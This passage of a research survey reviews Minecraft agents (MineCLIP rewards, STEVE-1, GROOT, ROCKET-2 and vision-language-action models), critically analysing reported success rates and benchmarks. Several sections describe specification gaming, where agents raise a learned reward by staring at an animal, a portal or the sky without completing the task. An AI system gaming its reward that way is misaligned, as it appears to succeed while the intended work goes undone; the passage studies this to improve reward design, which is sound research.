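| Hunt a sheep | 8.1 | 0.0 | 41.9 | 0.3 |
| Fight a spider | 80.5 | 60.1 | 87.5 | 47.8 |
| Fight a zombie | 47.3 | 72.3 | 49.8 | 8.8 |
| Fight a zombie pigman | 1.6 | 0.0 | 13.6 | 0.0 |
| Fight an enderman | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 |

The MineCLIP reward clearly helped, since agents learned almost nothing about handling farm animals from the success bonus alone. Agents rewarded by OpenAI's original CLIP, which had not been trained on Minecraft videos, never succeeded at any of these tasks. Fan and colleagues call MineCLIP competitive with the hand-written reward because a statistical test found no significant difference (p = 0.40). But the test compared only eight tasks, and results varied greatly between training runs (by 37 percentage points either way for milking a cow), so the test could easily have missed a real difference.

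The four animal tasks come close to the test of instruction-following that Minecraft needs. Cows, sheep and pigs stood around the agent, and an attempt failed if the agent acted on the wrong animal. A single agent had a success rate of 83.5% for hunting cows but 8.1% for hunting sheep, although both hunts need the same actions. We can't tell from the success rates whether it attacked the wrong animal or failed to catch the right one. A later agent, which learned all 12 tasks by copying successful attempts, had a success rate of 73.5% for shearing sheep. It did better than the earlier agent at hunting sheep (27.0%) but worse at hunting cows (46.8%).

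On the creative tasks, the attention version reached success rates of 91.6% for digging a hole, 97.6% for laying carpet, 37.4% for finding a Nether portal and 33.4% for finding an ocean. These figures are weaker evidence than the ones above because MineCLIP provided both the reward and the judgement of success. Fan and colleagues checked its judgements against 100 human-labelled successes and 100 human-labelled failures per task. The F1 score, which reaches 100% only when a classifier finds every success and accepts no failures, was at least 97%. On YouTube clips of harder tasks, it fell to 78.7% for building a farm and 63.7% for building a house. Even on the easy tasks, an agent trained for a long time to raise the MineCLIP score may find ways of doing so that the labelled attempts did not contain. Other ways of judging creative tasks avoid this problem by not using the reward model as the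 judge.

### Unseen scenery and new requests

Fan and colleagues also ran the trained agents in 27 combinations of weather, lighting and terrain not seen in training. Success at milking a cow was unaffected, at 64.8%. Success at hunting a cow fell from 83.5% to 55.9%, fighting a spider from 80.5% to 62.1%, and fighting a zombie from 47.3% to 39.9%. Agents that used the original CLIP to process images and learned by imitation lost more, with success at hunting a cow falling from 72.7% to 16.7%. Training on varied Minecraft video therefore probably helped the agents recognise animals in unfamiliar scenery.

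The agent did much worse on new requests, succeeding in 1.3% of attempts to hunt a pig and 1.6% of attempts to harvest spider string. After further reinforcement learning, with about 5% as much experience as the original training, it succeeded in 46.0% and 36.5%. An agent trained from scratch on the same amount of experience as this further training reached 0.0% and 12.5%. *STEVE-1*, which uses MineCLIP's vectors as goals for a VPT policy, describes the original result as a failure to generalize.

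Fan and colleagues explain that the agent had never interacted with pigs and so did not know how. This explanation is incomplete, because the agent could already chase and hit a cow. Pigs had also appeared in the animal tasks only as distractors, so acting on one had always been a mistake. The agent would have earned the same success bonuses whether its goal was "hunt the animal in the sentence" or "hunt cows and sheep, and leave pigs alone". Shah and colleagues count a system as capable of a task if a little tuning is enough to make it perform the task, and by that standard the agent may have been capable of hunting pigs. But diagnosing goal misgeneralization would also require a record of what the agent did instead, and Fan and colleagues report only the success rates.

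Each task had one fixed wording in training and testing, so the experiments do not show whether an agent that obeys "hunt a cow" would also obey "kill that cow for me". The wording can affect the reward as well as the policy. *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* (2023) found that more descriptive and specific prompts made better rewards for opening an app on Android.

### When the words do not match the picture

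In their narration, players talk about their plans, their subscribers and what happened yesterday. Jiang and colleagues found that most videos in MineDojo's database showed little of use for learning basic game concepts, and that the narration often did not match what was on screen at the time. When they trained agents with the released version of MineCLIP, the agent asked to hunt a chicken tended to keep looking at the sky. They took this to mean that MineCLIP gave views of the sky high scores for a sentence about chickens, and blamed the mismatched narration.

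To correct this, they transcribed the audio again with better software, kept passages that named Minecraft objects, and cut each clip where the scene changed. They then ranked 1.28 million pairs, mainly by how large the named object appeared on screen, and kept the top 640,000, as many as Fan and colleagues had used. With MineCLIP retrained on these pairs, the agent succeeded at hunting chickens in 15.3% of attempts, up from zero. The new data was still far from clean. Given a clip and 4,096 transcripts, the retrained model ranked the right transcript first only 12.4% of the time.

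### When looking is enough

Better narration does not solve the problem in the sheep example, where the agent collects its reward without touching the sheep. Fan and colleagues saw this themselves. With static objects such as a Nether portal, agents could learn to stare at the object without moving closer. For these tasks, they changed the reward to the increase in probability since the previous step:

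r_t = P_t − P_(t−1)

Over an episode, these rewards add up to the last probability minus the first, so an agent gains nothing by standing still and staring. But the new formula failed with animals, which move in and out of view. Success at hunting a cow fell from 83.5% with the original formula to zero with the new one. *Do Embodied Agents Dream of Pixelated Sheep* (2023) uses a different remedy, rewarding the agent only when the score reaches a new maximum for the episode.

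According to *Visual Grounding for Object-Level Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang and Lu, 2024), agents also tend to watch a target animal from afar because the MineCLIP reward is uncorrelated with their distance from it. "Uncorrelated" is too strong, because Jiang and colleagues had measured a correlation of 0.62 between the reward and the size of a cow on screen (on a logarithmic scale), and a nearer cow looks bigger. But the correlation is loose, and an agent far from a cow needs a clear signal that a few steps forward are an improvement.

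Two corrections use the target's size on screen. The first, CLIP4MC, is Jiang and colleagues' modified version of MineCLIP. When the named object fills less than 2% of the picture, training sometimes treats a matching pair as a mismatch, with probability

P_swap = 0.5 · max(0, 1 − size / (0.02 · picture size))

A distant cow therefore ends up with a lower similarity to "cow" than a near one, and the correlation with size rises to 0.81.

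The second is Jiang and Lu's "focal reward". They adapted MineCLIP to mark which patches of the picture contain the target, and the reward is the average of these marks, with more weight on the centre. Without this weighting, when two animals were present, the reward could encourage the agent to keep both in view and approach neither. The weighting raised success at hunting a cow from 14.5% to 67.0%.

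The table gives success rates for hunting, in percent. The 2023 columns come from Jiang and colleagues and the 2024 columns from Jiang and Lu.

| Target | 2023: released MineCLIP | 2023: cleaned data | 2023: CLIP4MC | 2024: released MineCLIP | 2024: focal reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow | 11.6 | 17.3 | 39.8 | 3.8 | 71.3 |
| Sheep | 28.5 | 33.0 | 45.9 | 5.3 | 68.8 |
| Pig | 1.5 | 14.1 | 30.6 | 2.3 | 58.3 |
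| Chicken | 0.0 | 15.3 | 26.1 | 0.0 | 29.5 |

Both corrections improved hunting considerably. But in Jiang and colleagues' experiments, agents trained with the released MineCLIP succeeded at hunting cows 11.6% and 3.8% of the time, compared with 83.5% in Fan and colleagues' experiments. Jiang and colleagues left out the step in which agents copy their own best attempts, and used different actions. Success rates in these experiments depend on the whole training procedure as well as the reward.

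Jiang and Lu acknowledge that the focal reward depends only on the object named in the sentence, so "hunt a cow" and "milk a cow" give the same reward for approaching the cow, and only the success bonus distinguishes them. *RL-GPT* also rewards agents for approaching a target, but measures the distance with the simulator's sensors. *Auto MC-Reward* (2023) replaces similarity scoring with a reward designed by a language model.

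### Sentences that similarity handles badly

Some instructions depend on a small word or the order of events. In *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested similarity rewards in three simpler games, including Crafter, a two-dimensional imitation of Minecraft. They altered matching pairs of behaviour and instruction so that they no longer matched, for example by adding "do not" to the instruction or reversing the order of two steps, and found that the models still gave these pairs high scores. They did not test MineCLIP, but a reward with this weakness would do little to teach an agent to get wool from a sheep "without killing it".

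In Crafter, the two agents with similarity rewards scored 9.4 and 10.8, while an agent with only the game's own reward scored 16.8. Rewarding the wrong behaviour did more damage than failing to reward the right behaviour. Huang and colleagues therefore rewarded the agent only once per instruction, when the similarity passed a threshold set from known successes, and gave smaller rewards for instructions that seemed to be completed too often. This tripled one agent's score in Minigrid, a game of navigation and simple objects, from 12.4 to 37.5, but the same agent's score in Crafter fell from 9.4 to 8.0.

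A newer type of reward model, which answers yes or no when asked whether an attempt succeeded, can have the same problem. *VLAW* (2026) found that such a model labelled too many failed attempts as successes, and substantially reduced these errors by accepting a "yes" only when its probability exceeded 0.8. But *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* found that agents trained purely on a learned reward also improved at the real task in the environments it tested, which did not include Minecraft, with no sign of reward hacking within the training budget.

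### Which failures count as specification gaming

The agent that watches the sky appears to exploit a flaw in the MineCLIP part of its reward, which is specification gaming, but it also failed to learn to hunt, which is a capability failure. The full reward favoured hunting, because it gave 100 points for a kill plus a tenth of the MineCLIP reward at each of up to 500 steps, so even a perfect view of the sky could earn less than 50 points. The evidence for gaming is indirect. Jiang and colleagues inferred the high MineCLIP score from the agent's behaviour and did not report the scores of the sky frames.

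The same applies to agents that stare at a cow or keep two animals in view. The creative tasks have no success bonus to favour the real outcome. An agent that raised the score without digging a proper hole would be a full case of specification gaming, and the automatic evaluation might count it as a success.

Attacking a cow when asked to hunt a sheep is harder to classify. It is goal misgeneralization if the training reward was correct, and specification gaming if MineCLIP gave high scores to attacks on cows under the sheep instruction. The game records which animal the agent hits, so researchers could find out which it was by comparing those records with MineCLIP's scores during training.

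## STEVE-1 and following short text instructions

Baker and colleagues' VPT agent could chop trees and dig, but text instructions had little effect on it, partly because players' commentary is a poor guide to what they are doing. STEVE-1, which researchers at the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute built in 2023, takes its training goals from recordings of gameplay. Whatever a player ended up doing counts as the goal of the actions just before it, a technique called hindsight relabelling. Each goal is a MineCLIP embedding, the vector that Fan and colleagues' scoring model computes for a short video clip. A second network learns to produce such vectors from text.

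### Turning recordings into goals

The policy trained on 54 million frames, about a month of play. About 39 million came from VPT's contractor recordings, in which people built houses or tried to get a diamond pickaxe. The other 15 million came from VPT agents playing on their own. *STEVE-1* describes switching at random between two versions of VPT during these runs, on average once every 1,000 steps, and sometimes turning the agent to face another way. These runs therefore contain many sudden changes of task, which should help a policy learn to switch tasks.

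To relabel a recording, a program marks frames at random intervals of 15 to 200 frames (0.75 to 10 seconds). MineCLIP turns the 16 frames leading up to each mark into a vector, which becomes the goal for every step since the previous mark. Suppose a player walks to a tree and hits it, and a mark falls just as a log breaks off. All the steps of walking, aiming and hitting then have the vector for a breaking log as their goal. If the mark had fallen two seconds earlier, the goal of the walking would have been to stand in front of a tree. Random marks produce many trivial goals, such as a glimpse of a hillside, but the researchers wanted a simple method that covered a wide range of goals.

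The researchers then fine-tuned VPT by behaviour cloning, with this loss averaged over the steps in the recordings:

L(θ) = −log p_θ(a_t | o_1, …, o_t, z_1, …, z_t)

Here a_t is the recorded action, o_1 to o_t are the frames so far, and z_1 to z_t are the goal vectors attached to those frames. Apart from z, this is the loss that trained VPT. At every frame, the network multiplies the goal vector by a learned matrix and adds the result to its encoding of the frame. The researchers trained the main agent on four graphics processors. They estimated that this cost about $60, based on the price of renting a different machine for 12 hours, and took roughly 1% of the computing already used for VPT.

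Most of the agent's skill probably came from VPT. When trained from random weights instead, the agent learned to collect dirt fairly well but could not find and chop down trees. The best starting point was a version of VPT already trained with reinforcement learning. Although the reward in that training had favoured a single goal, the diamond pickaxe, the fine-tuned agent could be steered towards other goals.

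### From a sentence to a goal vector

MineCLIP gives a sentence and a matching clip similar but not identical vectors, and the policy was trained only on clip vectors. A small second network therefore converts a sentence's vector into the vector of a clip that might match it. The researchers call this network a "prior", following the method behind the image generator DALL·E 2. "Translator" is less confusing here, since VPT is itself a behavioural prior. The translator is a conditional variational autoencoder, so it can produce a range of plausible clip vectors for one sentence.

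STEVE-1's training needed only 2,000 hand-labelled clips of 16 frames each, which together last 27 minutes and make up 0.06% of the recordings. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 wrote another 8,000 instructions. For each of the 10,000 instructions, a program searched 1,000 recorded episodes for the five clips whose vectors were closest to the instruction's vector, which added 50,000 pairs of instructions and clips.

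The search often found clips in which a player hits a block without breaking it. When the researchers gave the agent a goal from one of these clips, it avoided breaking blocks. The policy followed its goal closely, but the goal did not match the sentence's meaning. The researchers corrected this by taking each vector from eight frames later, when the block was more likely to have broken.

So few labels are enough because the policy learns to act from recordings without any text, and MineCLIP had already learned from narrated videos how Minecraft words relate to pictures. The translator only has to learn how the two kinds of vector differ. The researchers tested this by removing every instruction containing "dirt" or "dig", about 10% of the total, and retraining the translator. The agent still dug holes and collected dirt when asked, though its scores were slightly lower on all tasks. This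 shows that the translator can handle words missing from its own training, but the policy had seen plenty of digging and MineCLIP had seen the words.

The researchers also tried training the policy directly on sentence vectors for the clips that had labels. This worked less well than using clip vectors and a translator.

### Making the goal outweigh the habit

Even with goals that match the behaviour, the policy often ignored its instruction and did what VPT would have done anyway. The researchers reduced this problem with classifier-free guidance, a method from image generation. At each step, the network scores every action twice, once with the goal and once without it. The agent then uses a combination of the two:

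combined score = (1 + λ) · score with goal − λ · score without goal

These scores are logits, which a softmax turns into probabilities. λ sets the strength of the guidance, and at λ = 0 the agent uses only the scores computed with the goal. The researchers left out the goal vector 10% of the time during training so that the scores computed without a goal would be meaningful.

Suppose the agent is facing a tree, has been asked to "get dirt", and can either hit the tree or look down at the ground. The scores here are invented. Without the goal, hitting the tree scores 2.0 and looking down scores 0.0, so the agent looks down 12% of the time. With the goal, the scores are 1.5 and 0.5.

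| λ | Hit the tree | Look down | Probability of looking down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 27% |
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 50% |
| 3 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 88% |
| 6 | −1.5 | 3.5 | 99% |

Even at λ = 0, the goal makes the agent more likely to look down, but its habitual action is still more likely. Raising λ magnifies the goal's effect until looking down becomes the more likely action.

Too much guidance can make the agent likely to take actions that are almost never sensible, because it magnifies even a small increase in their scores. Suppose a third action, throwing away the tool in hand, scores −9.5 without the goal and −8.0 with it. At λ = 0 its probability is about 1 in 18,000. This rises to 8% at λ = 6 and 82% at λ = 10, because the goal happens to raise its score more than it raises the score for looking down.

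STEVE-1 collected the most wood and dirt at a λ of about 5 to 7, and less at higher values. With λ tuned for each task, it travelled 1.7 times as far as at λ = 0 and collected 7.5 times as much dirt, 15 times as much wood and 23 times as many seeds. The researchers describe the gains as "orders of magnitude", which exaggerates most of these figures.

Guidance changes no weights, so the agent at λ = 0 already had the skill to collect far more wood than it did. Someone watching it wander past trees after the instruction "chop a tree" could easily have mistaken this for a capability failure. Shah and colleagues' definition of capability allows for a little tuning, so the agent counts as capable because only one number had to be adjusted.

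### The early-game tests

The main tests covered 11 single-step tasks that fit into 2.5 minutes of play: digging, getting dirt, looking at the sky, breaking leaves, chopping a tree, collecting seeds, breaking a flower, exploring, swimming, going underwater and opening the inventory. For each prompt, the researchers ran 10 episodes in the same 10 worlds. They gave the goal either as text or as a 16-frame clip of someone doing the task, which bypasses the translator.

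The researchers took four measures from game data: the distance travelled and the largest number of logs, of seeds and of dirt blocks held at once. The table compares STEVE-1, given the relevant text, with both the early-game version of VPT, which receives no instruction, and the version that Baker and colleagues trained on players' speech.

| Measure | Compared with VPT without instructions | Compared with VPT trained on speech |
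|---|---|---|
| Dirt | 75 times as much | 3.3 times as much |
| Wood | 4.9 times as much | 4.4 times as much |
| Seeds | 22 times as many | 8.1 times as many |
| Distance | 4.3 times as far | 2.2 times as far |

The ratios in the first column depend heavily on what VPT does unprompted. VPT often gathers wood but seldom collects dirt, so an agent that digs on request easily beats it on dirt. The second column is a better test of steering, and it understates the gain because the speech-trained agent had episodes twice as long. However, the STEVE-1 averages are much less precise because they come from fewer episodes than the 1,000 per sentence that Baker and colleagues ran.

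A more direct test of instruction-following is to score the agent on one task while asking it for another. *STEVE-1* gives the amount of dirt collected under five text prompts:

| Prompt | Dirt blocks | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| "break a flower" | 0.7 | −0.2 to 1.6 |
| "collect seeds" | 2.7 | 0.9 to 4.5 |
| "dig as far as possible" | 3.9 | 2.8 to 5.0 |
| "get dirt" | 9.2 | 5.7 to 12.7 |
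| "get dirt" followed by four similar phrases, such as "gather a ton of dirt" | 26.7 | 19.9 to 33.5 |

The worlds are the same in every row, so the differences between rows come from the instructions. A rule such as "do whatever players usually do here" could not produce them. When asked for something unrelated to an item, the agent also collected less of that item than VPT did without instructions, so the goal suppresses some habits as well as adding new behaviour.

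But the last two prompts ask for the same thing, and the longer one produced almost three times as much dirt. Longer prompts also yielded 1.6 times as much wood and 3.3 times as many seeds. The longer prompt for seeds mentions breaking tall grass, which is how players get them, so it supplies a method as well as a goal. A person would treat "get dirt" and the string of near-synonyms as one request, but STEVE-1 represents them as different vectors, so a low score on the short version may reflect a poor translation rather than missing skill. Clips often worked better than text, which also suggests that some of the text's meaning is lost before it reaches the policy.

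For the remaining tasks, the researchers measured how close the agent's play came to the goal vector at any point in the episode. Because MineCLIP was used both to produce the goals and to score the play, they also watched videos of the clip-prompted runs and judged success themselves. MineCLIP's scores suggested confusion between digging and getting dirt, and between swimming and going underwater. In the videos, the requested behaviour was not the most frequent in three cases. The agent broke wood more than leaves when asked to break leaves, explored more than it swam when asked to swim, and swam more than it went underwater when asked to go underwater.

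These look like goal substitution, since wood is a more usual target than leaves and exploring is close to VPT's default behaviour, but the success rates alone cannot show whether an agent has switched goals or is still on its way to the original one. An agent that starts far from water has to explore before it can swim, and one told to dive has to enter the water first.

### Two prompts in a row

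STEVE-1 has to collect dirt before it can build a tower, and wood before it can make planks. When it was shown only a clip of the final task, it almost never succeeded. When it was shown a clip of collecting the material, then switched to the clip of the final task after 1,500 steps, it built a tower in 50% of episodes and made planks in 70%. It quickly turned its logs into planks after the switch, so it already had the crafting skill and had lacked only the materials.

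The training goals help to explain why STEVE-1 doesn't collect the materials unprompted. They are never more than 10 seconds ahead, and gathering enough dirt for a tower takes longer. The researchers tried raising the maximum to 15 and 20 seconds, but performance on the short tasks declined, perhaps because a player's current actions have less to do with what happens that far ahead. In a test that chains prompts, the person writing them does the planning. STEVE-1 could not build a house or obtain a diamond, and it struggled to craft a boat or a bookcase.

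The tower and the planks bring the total to 13 tasks, and *STEVE-1* reports that the agent "robustly" completes 12 of them. At least one of those 12 must therefore be a task it completed in only 50% or 70% of episodes, with help from a second prompt.

### A tie with an agent that gets no instructions

A more recent comparison is much less favourable to STEVE-1. *HISTEVE 1.0* (Tang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) compares its own vision-language-action agent with earlier ones on a set of tasks called OpenHA. On average, STEVE-1 succeeded in 4.4% of attempts and VPT, which receives no instructions, in 4.8%. The two agents had identical scores on a second benchmark, MineStudio, with only 15 attempts in each category: 20.0% for mining (three successes), 13.3% for killing (two), 0% for crafting and 6.7% for smelting (one).

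Tang and colleagues do not report which version of VPT they used, how they worded STEVE-1's prompts or how much guidance they applied. Their OpenHA scores for VPT and STEVE-1 probably come from the paper that introduced the benchmark, *OpenHA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025). The two papers' success rates for each agent match to the decimal place in all three groups of tasks, although the spreads around them differ. *OpenHA* does not give the prompts or the guidance either.

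The tie comes from 30 selected tasks, which each agent attempted more than 10 times. However, the researchers also report a second set of scores, from running the agents at least three times on each of more than 800 tasks. The table gives success rates in percent, and the average weights the three groups equally.

| Tasks | VPT, 30 tasks | STEVE-1, 30 tasks | VPT, 800+ tasks | STEVE-1, 800+ tasks |
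|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving and gathering | 10.1 | 8.4 | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Menus, such as crafting | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Combat | 3.6 | 4.9 | 3.6 | 3.9 |
| Average | 4.8 | 4.4 | 3.5 | 5.0 |

On the larger set, STEVE-1 led slightly in every group. Success also varied widely from task to task, so neither the tie nor this lead is conclusive.

The scores are most likely low because the tasks are harder. Wang and colleagues suggest that earlier agents were trained and tested on a narrower range of tasks, and they report success rates near zero on many other tasks, such as fishing and fighting creepers. If neither agent can catch a fish, we can't tell from their scores on that task whether they follow instructions. In its own tests, STEVE-1 could craft a wooden pickaxe only when it had the materials and was already looking at a crafting table.

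The agents may also have had very little time. The weakest agents' attempts lasted 377 to 398 steps on average, which suggests a limit of about 400 steps, or 20 seconds. STEVE-1's own tests ran for 3,000 steps. In Hafner and colleagues' tests, the VPT prior took nine minutes on average to get its first log, so 20 seconds would often be too short to reach a tree.

The form of the prompt probably also matters. In *GROOT*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) prompted STEVE-1 with clips in 600-frame (30-second) episodes, and it did better than their own agent on crafting tasks. On OpenHA's 30 tasks, it never completed a menu task. The two sets of tasks differ, so the comparison is only weak evidence, but it fits the earlier finding that STEVE-1 tends to do better with clips than with text.

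Finally, the goal may have had too little influence on the policy. Without guidance (λ = 0), STEVE-1 behaves much more like VPT, and that alone could produce a tie if the test was run this way. Running the 30 tasks at several values of λ would settle this. Giving the agent the wrong sentence for each task, as in the dirt experiment, would also help.

The dirt scores make it implausible that STEVE-1 generally ignores its instructions. It responds to them on a few common tasks, but a benchmark made up mostly of other tasks is unlikely to detect this. VPT's 10.1% shows how often an agent completes the moving and gathering tasks without being asked. An instructed agent has to do clearly better than that for its successes to be evidence that it followed its instructions.

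### Other ways to state a goal

Later agents changed what the policy receives as its goal. Cai and colleagues argue that an outcome leaves out the procedure, since a picture of a finished house does not show how to build it. The goal for their agent, GROOT, is a longer video of someone doing the task. One network, the encoder, compresses the video into a goal embedding, and a policy learns to reproduce the player's actions from that embedding and the frames so far. Both networks train together on this loss:

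L = Σ −log π(a_t | s_1, …, s_t, g) + β · KL(q(g | s_1, …, s_T), p(g | s_1, …, s_t)), summed over the steps t

The first term is behaviour cloning with a goal g, where s_1 to s_t are the frames up to the present. In the second, q is the encoder, which receives the whole video up to its last frame s_T, and p is a similar network that receives only the beginning. This term is a penalty, with weight β, that grows when g contains information that could not be predicted from the beginning. Suppose a player with an axe stands in front of a tree and might chop it or walk past. The embedding has to record which of the two happens, because the policy needs that information to predict the player's actions, but the penalty discourages storing details that do not help with this prediction.

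GROOT needs no text labels and did not start from VPT's weights. Ten players compared pairs of videos from different agents on 30 tasks. GROOT scored 150 Elo points above the best earlier agent, which corresponds to winning about 70% of comparisons. Its advantage was largest on building and tool use, where the order of steps matters. It built a snow golem, which requires stacking two snow blocks and a carved pumpkin, in 60% of attempts. Many of its failures came from selecting the wrong item from the row at the bottom of the screen, which looks more like a perception problem than a wrong goal. The user also has to find a suitable video, which can be ambiguous because it shows many things besides the one that matters.

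MrSteve (Park, Cho and Ahn, 2025) addresses a different limitation of STEVE-1, which inherits VPT's short memory and so cannot use frames from a minute ago to find a cow or a lake. MrSteve adds the "what-where-when memory" named in its title. Tang and colleagues list it among recent attempts to combine planning with a learned policy.

ROCKET-1 and ROCKET-2 replace the description of a goal with a marked object. ROCKET-1 receives a mask that outlines the target in the agent's current view. In tests that start from text, the vision-language model Molmo finds the object, and the segmentation model SAM draws the mask. The view changes whenever the agent moves, so the mask soon goes out of date. *Steering Visuomotor Policy in Open Worlds via Cross-View Goal Alignment* (Cai, Mu and colleagues, 2026) reports that ROCKET-1 succeeded more than 80% of the time when Molmo located the object every three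 frames, but this made it slow. With less frequent updates, it succeeded much less often. ROCKET-1 also cannot accept a target that is out of sight.

Their own agent, ROCKET-2, receives a single picture with the target object masked, and the type of interaction, such as "use", "break" or "kill entity". The picture can come from another person's viewpoint, so the policy has to recognise the same object from wherever it is standing. Copying actions was not enough to teach this, so the researchers also trained the network to predict, at each frame, where the centre of the target is on the screen and whether the target is visible.

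This method also labels its training data in hindsight. A program finds a moment when a contractor interacted with an object, marks the object, and tracks it backwards through the earlier frames. The labels therefore show which object the contractor acted on, rather than what the outcome looked like, as in STEVE-1.

The difference matters when several similar objects are in view. In one of Cai and colleagues' 12 tests, two fenced areas each contain a sheep, and the agent has to kill the one on the right and fails if it kills the other. STEVE-1 and GROOT succeeded in less than 20% of attempts on most of these tasks, which the researchers attribute mainly to how poorly text and video prompts convey location. ROCKET-2 matched or exceeded ROCKET-1's best results on most of the tasks and ran three to six times faster. In a demonstration, a person marked a hay bale that the agent couldn't see behind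 a house, and the agent went round the house and found it.

Marking an object also makes the request for wool less ambiguous. With shears in hand, "use" on a marked sheep means shearing it, while "kill entity" means killing it, so the policy does not have to infer the difference from a sentence. But a person or another model still has to choose the object and the interaction, and may choose wrongly. A request to build a house is harder to express this way, because nobody can mark a house that does not exist yet.

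## Vision-language models trained to use the keyboard and mouse

A vision-language-action (VLA) model starts as a general model that answers questions about pictures. Its developers then train it to respond to a screenshot and an instruction with key presses and mouse movements. It does not need a separate network to turn a sentence into a goal vector, as STEVE-1 did, or other models to find the object that a sentence names, as ROCKET-1 did. The developers hope the model will keep what it learned in pretraining, so that it does not have to learn from gameplay alone what a sheep looks like or what "smelt" means.

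JARVIS-VLA, which Muyao Li, Zihao Wang and others presented in 2025, established the method for training these models in Minecraft. HiSTEVE, the 2026 agent by Tang and colleagues, uses the same method and adds reinforcement learning and a planner. Both policies have about 7 billion parameters, compared with 0.5 billion for the largest VPT model.

### Key presses as tokens

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To let it play, researchers reserve some tokens in its vocabulary for the controls. At each step, HiSTEVE's policy receives the instruction and the current screenshot, and writes one token for each group of keys and buttons, one for horizontal mouse movement and one for vertical. Each mouse movement falls into one of 21 bins, which are narrow for small movements and wide for large ones. A program turns the tokens into keyboard and mouse inputs,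 and the game advances by a twentieth of a second before the next step.

Imitation can then use the ordinary loss for language models:

L = −Σ log p(a_k | a_1, …, a_(k−1), o, u, c), summed over the tokens k of the recorded action

Here o is the screenshot, u is the instruction, and c marks whether the task takes place in a menu or in the world. This is behaviour cloning, as in VPT, with an instruction added. HiSTEVE's policy receives only one frame at a time, whereas VPT could barely chop a log without its memory. HiSTEVE's scores on short tasks suggest that a policy can work with single frames if it has trained on them throughout.

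The marker c deals with the ambiguity of mouse movements, which turn the camera in the world but move a cursor in a menu. Tang and colleagues measured how differently world and menu tasks change the network's weights during training, and found the largest conflict in the layers that rescale its internal signals. They gave menus separate mouse tokens and a separate copy of those scaling weights.

MineStudio Bench has 20 short tasks, five each of mining, killing, crafting and smelting, with three attempts at each. After the same stages of training, the policy scored 41.1% on this benchmark without the two changes and 80.7% with both. Much of its apparent clumsiness therefore came from how the network represented its controls.

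### Knowledge, imitation and reward

In the first stage of HiSTEVE's training, the model learns to answer written questions about Minecraft, describe screenshots, and answer questions about them, such as which type of landscape a screenshot shows. This stage includes no gameplay. Tang and colleagues took its data from the JARVIS-VLA release and removed near-duplicates.

The second stage is imitation, mostly of VPT's contractor recordings, which the researchers cut into clips of one short task each. *GROW* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple way to label such clips. If the player's inventory gains a piece of iron ore, a program labels the play since the last completed task "mine iron ore". This is hindsight relabelling, as in STEVE-1, but the label comes from the game's own records, so it is much more likely to match what the player did. Because each label names only one outcome,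 these labels give a policy no practice with conditions such as "without killing it".

Players rarely use some recipes, so Tang and colleagues wrote scripts to generate ten recordings for each crafting or smelting recipe that the collection lacked. They also balanced the clips so that half showed menus. Some of their instructions, such as "Collect the pumpkin by holding left button", include a method as well as a goal.

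JARVIS-VLA relied on staged training of this kind, without HiSTEVE's third stage, reinforcement learning. In that stage, HiSTEVE's policy attempts a task several times from the same starting point, and the game's records determine which attempts succeeded. For a task such as collecting a log, the inventory has to hold more logs than at the start, so breaking the block without picking up the log does not count. Menu tasks also bring credit for partial progress, such as putting the right materials in the right slots:

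r_t = Φ(s_(t+1)) − Φ(s_t) + a bonus when the task is first complete

Φ(s) measures how much of the menu task is done in state s. The policy is rewarded only for changes in Φ, as in Fan and colleagues' reward for static objects, so it gains nothing by staying at a half-finished recipe.

The learning rule, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares the attempts with one another:

A_i = (R_i − mean of the group's scores) / standard deviation of the group's scores

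Suppose one of four attempts succeeds and scores 1, while the others score 0. The successful attempt gets an advantage A of 1.73 and the failures get −0.58 each. Training then makes the successful attempt's actions more likely and the others' less likely. If all four get the same score, the comparison gives no signal. An attempt can fail after many correct steps, so Tang and colleagues also compare short segments of successful and failed attempts that began in similar states.

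### Writing an abstract action before the keystrokes

The instruction "chop down a tree" does not determine whether to press W or turn left. Wang and colleagues, in the OpenHA project, compared several kinds of intermediate step between the sentence and the keys. In a hierarchical agent, a vision-language model writes an abstract action A, and a smaller policy converts it into inputs a:

A ~ π_high(A | screen, instruction), then a ~ π_low(a | screen, A)

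The smaller policy never receives the instruction, so it has no access to anything that A leaves out.

For the comparison, the researchers built OpenHA, the suite on which VPT and STEVE-1 scored poorly. They wrote and checked more than 800 tasks by hand. These include "embodied" tasks (moving and mining in the world), menu tasks (crafting or smelting), and combat tasks. The test worlds did not appear in training. The table gives success rates in percent.

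| Intermediate step | Example | Embodied | Menus | Combat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion | "Go forward, turn left" | 27.4 | 0.0 | 4.3 |
| Grounding | Approach the sheep at a given point on the screen | 37.1 | 6.7 | 26.5 |
| Language skill | "Chop down trees" | 11.3 | 6.3 | 6.5 |
| Latent | One of 15,000 codes learned from recordings | 24.4 | 3.0 | 8.5 |
| None | Key presses written as text | 27.0 | 25.8 | 10.0 |

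Grounding did best in the game world and in combat because it ties the action to a visible object. Motion commands failed completely in menus, where they cannot specify which item to click. But the ranking varied by task. The motion agent killed a sheep in nearly 100% of attempts, and the language-skill agent chopped down trees in 95%. The format also limits which goals the agent can pass to the low-level policy, since "go forward" is the same command whether the user wants to shear the sheep or kill it.

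Wang and colleagues then had a single model write both parts, which they call a chain of action:

P(A, a | instruction, screen) = P(A | instruction, screen) · P(a | instruction, screen, A)

When told to chop down a tree, the model first writes a description of the action, attacking an oak log at a certain point on the screen, and then writes the keys that take it there. The instruction remains available while it chooses the keys. To create training examples, a program applied fixed rules to VPT's recordings to describe what the player was about to do. Writing the descriptions slows the model, and the grounding version ran at 1.22 frames per second, compared with 5.61 for its hierarchical counterpart.

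The benefit is less clear than Wang and colleagues suggest. They report that a chain of action raised the motion agent's success in combat from 4.3% to 25.6%, but elsewhere their paper gives the same figures for a different model, the OpenHA agent, which was trained on a mixture of formats. In that part of the paper, the model trained with motion alone scored 15.8% in combat. The corresponding grounding model scored 14.8% in combat and 24.9% on embodied tasks, well below the hierarchical grounding agent in the table.

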